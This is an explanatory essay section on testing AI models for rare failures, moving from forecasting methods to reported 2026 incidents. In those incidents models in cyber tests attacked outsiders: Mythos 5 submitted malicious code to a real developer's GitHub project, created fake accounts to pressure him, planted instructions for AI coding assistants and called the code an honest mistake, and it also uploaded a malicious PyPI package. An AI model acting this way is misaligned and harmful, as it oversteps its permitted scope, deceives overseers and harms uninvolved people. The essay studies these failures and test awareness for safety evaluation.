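Three million tests may be feasible when each is a short question, but not when each takes an agent many hours. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues propose a way to forecast rare behaviour from far fewer prompts. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. For a specific piece of text, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model gives each token, even when the text is so unlikely that it would almost never appear in a test.

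Most prompts have a negligible elicitation probability, so much of the risk comes from the worst few. The more prompts people send, the worse the worst one is likely to be. Let pₙ be the largest elicitation probability one would expect among n prompts. Jones and colleagues found that

−log(−log pₙ)

rises roughly in a straight line with log n. They fit the line to the largest probabilities in a small sample and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release.

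For example, suppose the worst of 1,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 10,000 has 10⁻⁵. On a straight line of this kind, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by 5/6, so it goes from 6 to 5, then to about 4.2, 3.5 and 2.9. The worst of ten million prompts would therefore produce the behaviour about once in 800 attempts. Yet if the developer had run the first 10,000 prompts once each, they would have had at most a 10 percent chance of seeing any failures.

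The researchers predicted several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. These forecasts may be far too optimistic if users send different kinds of prompts from the testers, or if an attacker searches for bad ones. They also assume that the worst prompts get worse gradually, so they would miss a failure set off by one unusual phrase if no test prompt produced a milder version of it.

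### An attack that the model could recognise as harmful

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cyber tests in which the models had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July. Some of the models had been acting against people and organisations outside the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that seven models made 122 runs, and that AISI confirmed 19 actions outside the permitted scope in ten of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

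The models were supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods, failed, and then tried to attack through a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The project belonged to a real developer with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to press the developer to approve it, and tried to plant instructions for AI coding assistants. When an outsider warned that the code was malicious, the model described it as an honest mistake and tried to reintroduce it in another form. The developer never approved it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that nobody came to real harm.

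One possible excuse is that Mythos 5 mistook the developer for part of the simulation, since it referred to its targets as "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was real, had nothing to do with the test, and was on the real internet. In separate runs from the same summary, they let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, with another model simulating the internet, and asked it direct questions about the developer and the scope of the test.

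With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it continued the task, the additions made no difference, and it kept attacking in all 25 runs even with all 16. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but five other models, three from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, including Mythos 5.

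Asking Mythos 5 about harm draws its attention to harm, so its answers are not direct evidence of what it was computing while it attacked. They do show that it could draw the right conclusion from the information it had. This supports a claim that the model can recognise harm, but the attack still counts against a claim that it avoids harming people. A developer who had tested Mythos 5 only by asking it questions would have overestimated its safety. Probes can mislead a developer in the same way when they detect correct answers inside a model that the model doesn't give.

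The reasoning models wrote while attacking was not much more reassuring. Depending on the model, they considered harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which they attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 clearly invalid reasons that models gave when asked why they thought the developer was simulated. The most common, in about 90 percent of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. Many human programmers use Claude, so the file doesn't show whether the developer was simulated. Every invalid reason supported the conclusion that would let the attack continue, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. The researchers therefore suspect motivated reasoning, in which a model's conclusions depend partly on whether they allow it to finish the task. They suggest that training may have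 rewarded this, but they could not check without access to the training data.

They tested eight models on 100 simulated security exercises to find out how common the behaviour was. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. For the other runs, it lists the main reason in the model's reasoning for not trying.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
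|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

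For the two models with no attempts, the 3/n rule gives upper bounds on the attempt rate of 1 percent for Opus 5.5 and 0.6 percent for GPT-5.5. Both bounds are probably too low, because the runs repeat the same 100 exercises three or five times. If repeats of an exercise tend to end the same way, the effective sample size is closer to 100 and the bound is closer to 3 percent.

GPT-5.5's 500 clean runs are especially weak support for a reliability argument because they are informative only about similar exercises. The model mostly held back because an attack looked impractical, so it might well attack where the obstacles were smaller. In the replay of the July incident, which started with an attack already under way, GPT-5.5 frequently continued it.

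Opus 5.5 attacked in neither experiment and is the best candidate for a real improvement. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected that someone was testing their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which considered this possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, it may behave worse in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32 percent attack rate might overestimate how often it would attack a real person. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, whether or not it believed the results were real.

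### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of its 43 runs, with internet access deliberately enabled and without the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases. Those conditions matter for a safety case about the released product, because the safeguards might have stopped the attacks, but they are less relevant to whether the model itself is reliable. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic rated the case about as serious as an earlier one, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library.

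Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models did much better, but not on why. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. AISI seems right to keep that possibility open for now. Anthropic has evidence that extra alignment training reduces biased reasoning, but it comes from another test, which a model might also recognise.

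In September, Anthropic had already published *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, about four other cases in which Claude models got into real systems. In the most serious, Mythos 5 was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout, the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

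Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the history of the task. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described its evidence that way after only 1 percent of its actions. So it could tell real systems from simulated ones, but it mostly failed to do so during the task.

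Just before the model committed to the upload, the researchers gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real. With this change, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45 percent. Only an unmistakable statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of runs.

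The effect of reminders about the permitted scope wore off quickly. The model stopped at once in 90 percent of runs when a reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55 percent after one further turn of its own work, and in 40 percent after three. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues mainly because it has already started. For a claim that Mythos 5 can follow a scope instruction, momentum is an auxiliary factor, and removing it reveals the competence. But a company that wants to leave the model working alone for ten hours cannot treat momentum as auxiliary, because the model will be doing long stretches of its own work.

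Anthropic's audits before release did not find misalignment this severe. Running more of the same audits would not have revealed this behaviour, because none of them included a security exercise with mixed signs of reality and simulation and no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added one, but it expects that other gaps remain.

### What internal evidence can add now

Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's activations during the PyPI incident, using two tools. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph of English, and the template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word. The autoencoder's text can contain fabricated details, and the template lens only scores single words, so the researchers gave substantial weight to a finding only when both tools indicated similar concepts.

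Together, the tools gave weak evidence that what Mythos 5 wrote was sometimes inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state warranted, but not enough to decide whether the model had been dishonest. The researchers trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than the internal evidence, mainly because they have more experience with those sources. But the answers varied with how the researchers asked. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 13 percent of the time when asked in the ordinary way, and 27 percent of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note. A reliable internal measure would be valuable because it would not depend on what the model writes.

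In an inability argument, internal evidence is currently most useful for warning that a model may have a dangerous capability. An evaluator who finds that the model represents the steps of a dangerous task knows what to try to elicit next, and may avoid thousands of untargeted attempts. Proving from internal evidence that the capability is absent would require a nearly complete account of the network, which no one has for a large model.

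Incomplete explanations cause even more trouble in a reliability argument. If researchers found a mechanism that accounted for a model's behaviour in 99 percent of cases, 100,000 of every ten million uses would still be unexplained. That is ten times the 10,000 failures that could still occur after 3,000 clean tests. Current explanations, such as the one for addition in Llama 3.1 8B, are much less complete.

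Knowing a model's mechanism can help researchers design better tests. If they find that a model adds numbers by a method that tends to be wrong by exactly ten, they can test the sums where that error is most likely instead of picking sums at random. They can also look for a rival mechanism and write test cases in which that mechanism would give a harmful answer.

Internal evidence might also help with the dispute over the newer models. If a network represents that it is being tested, researchers can suppress that representation and run the test again. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some tests the model then misbehaved more often. Running the same experiment on Opus 5.5 in AISI's 100 exercises, with random directions suppressed as a control, would directly test AISI's worry. If the attacks returned only when researchers suppressed the representation of being tested,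 the 300 clean runs would be very weak evidence in a safety case. If the attacks did not return, that would be encouraging, though the model might detect tests in some way the researchers had not suppressed.
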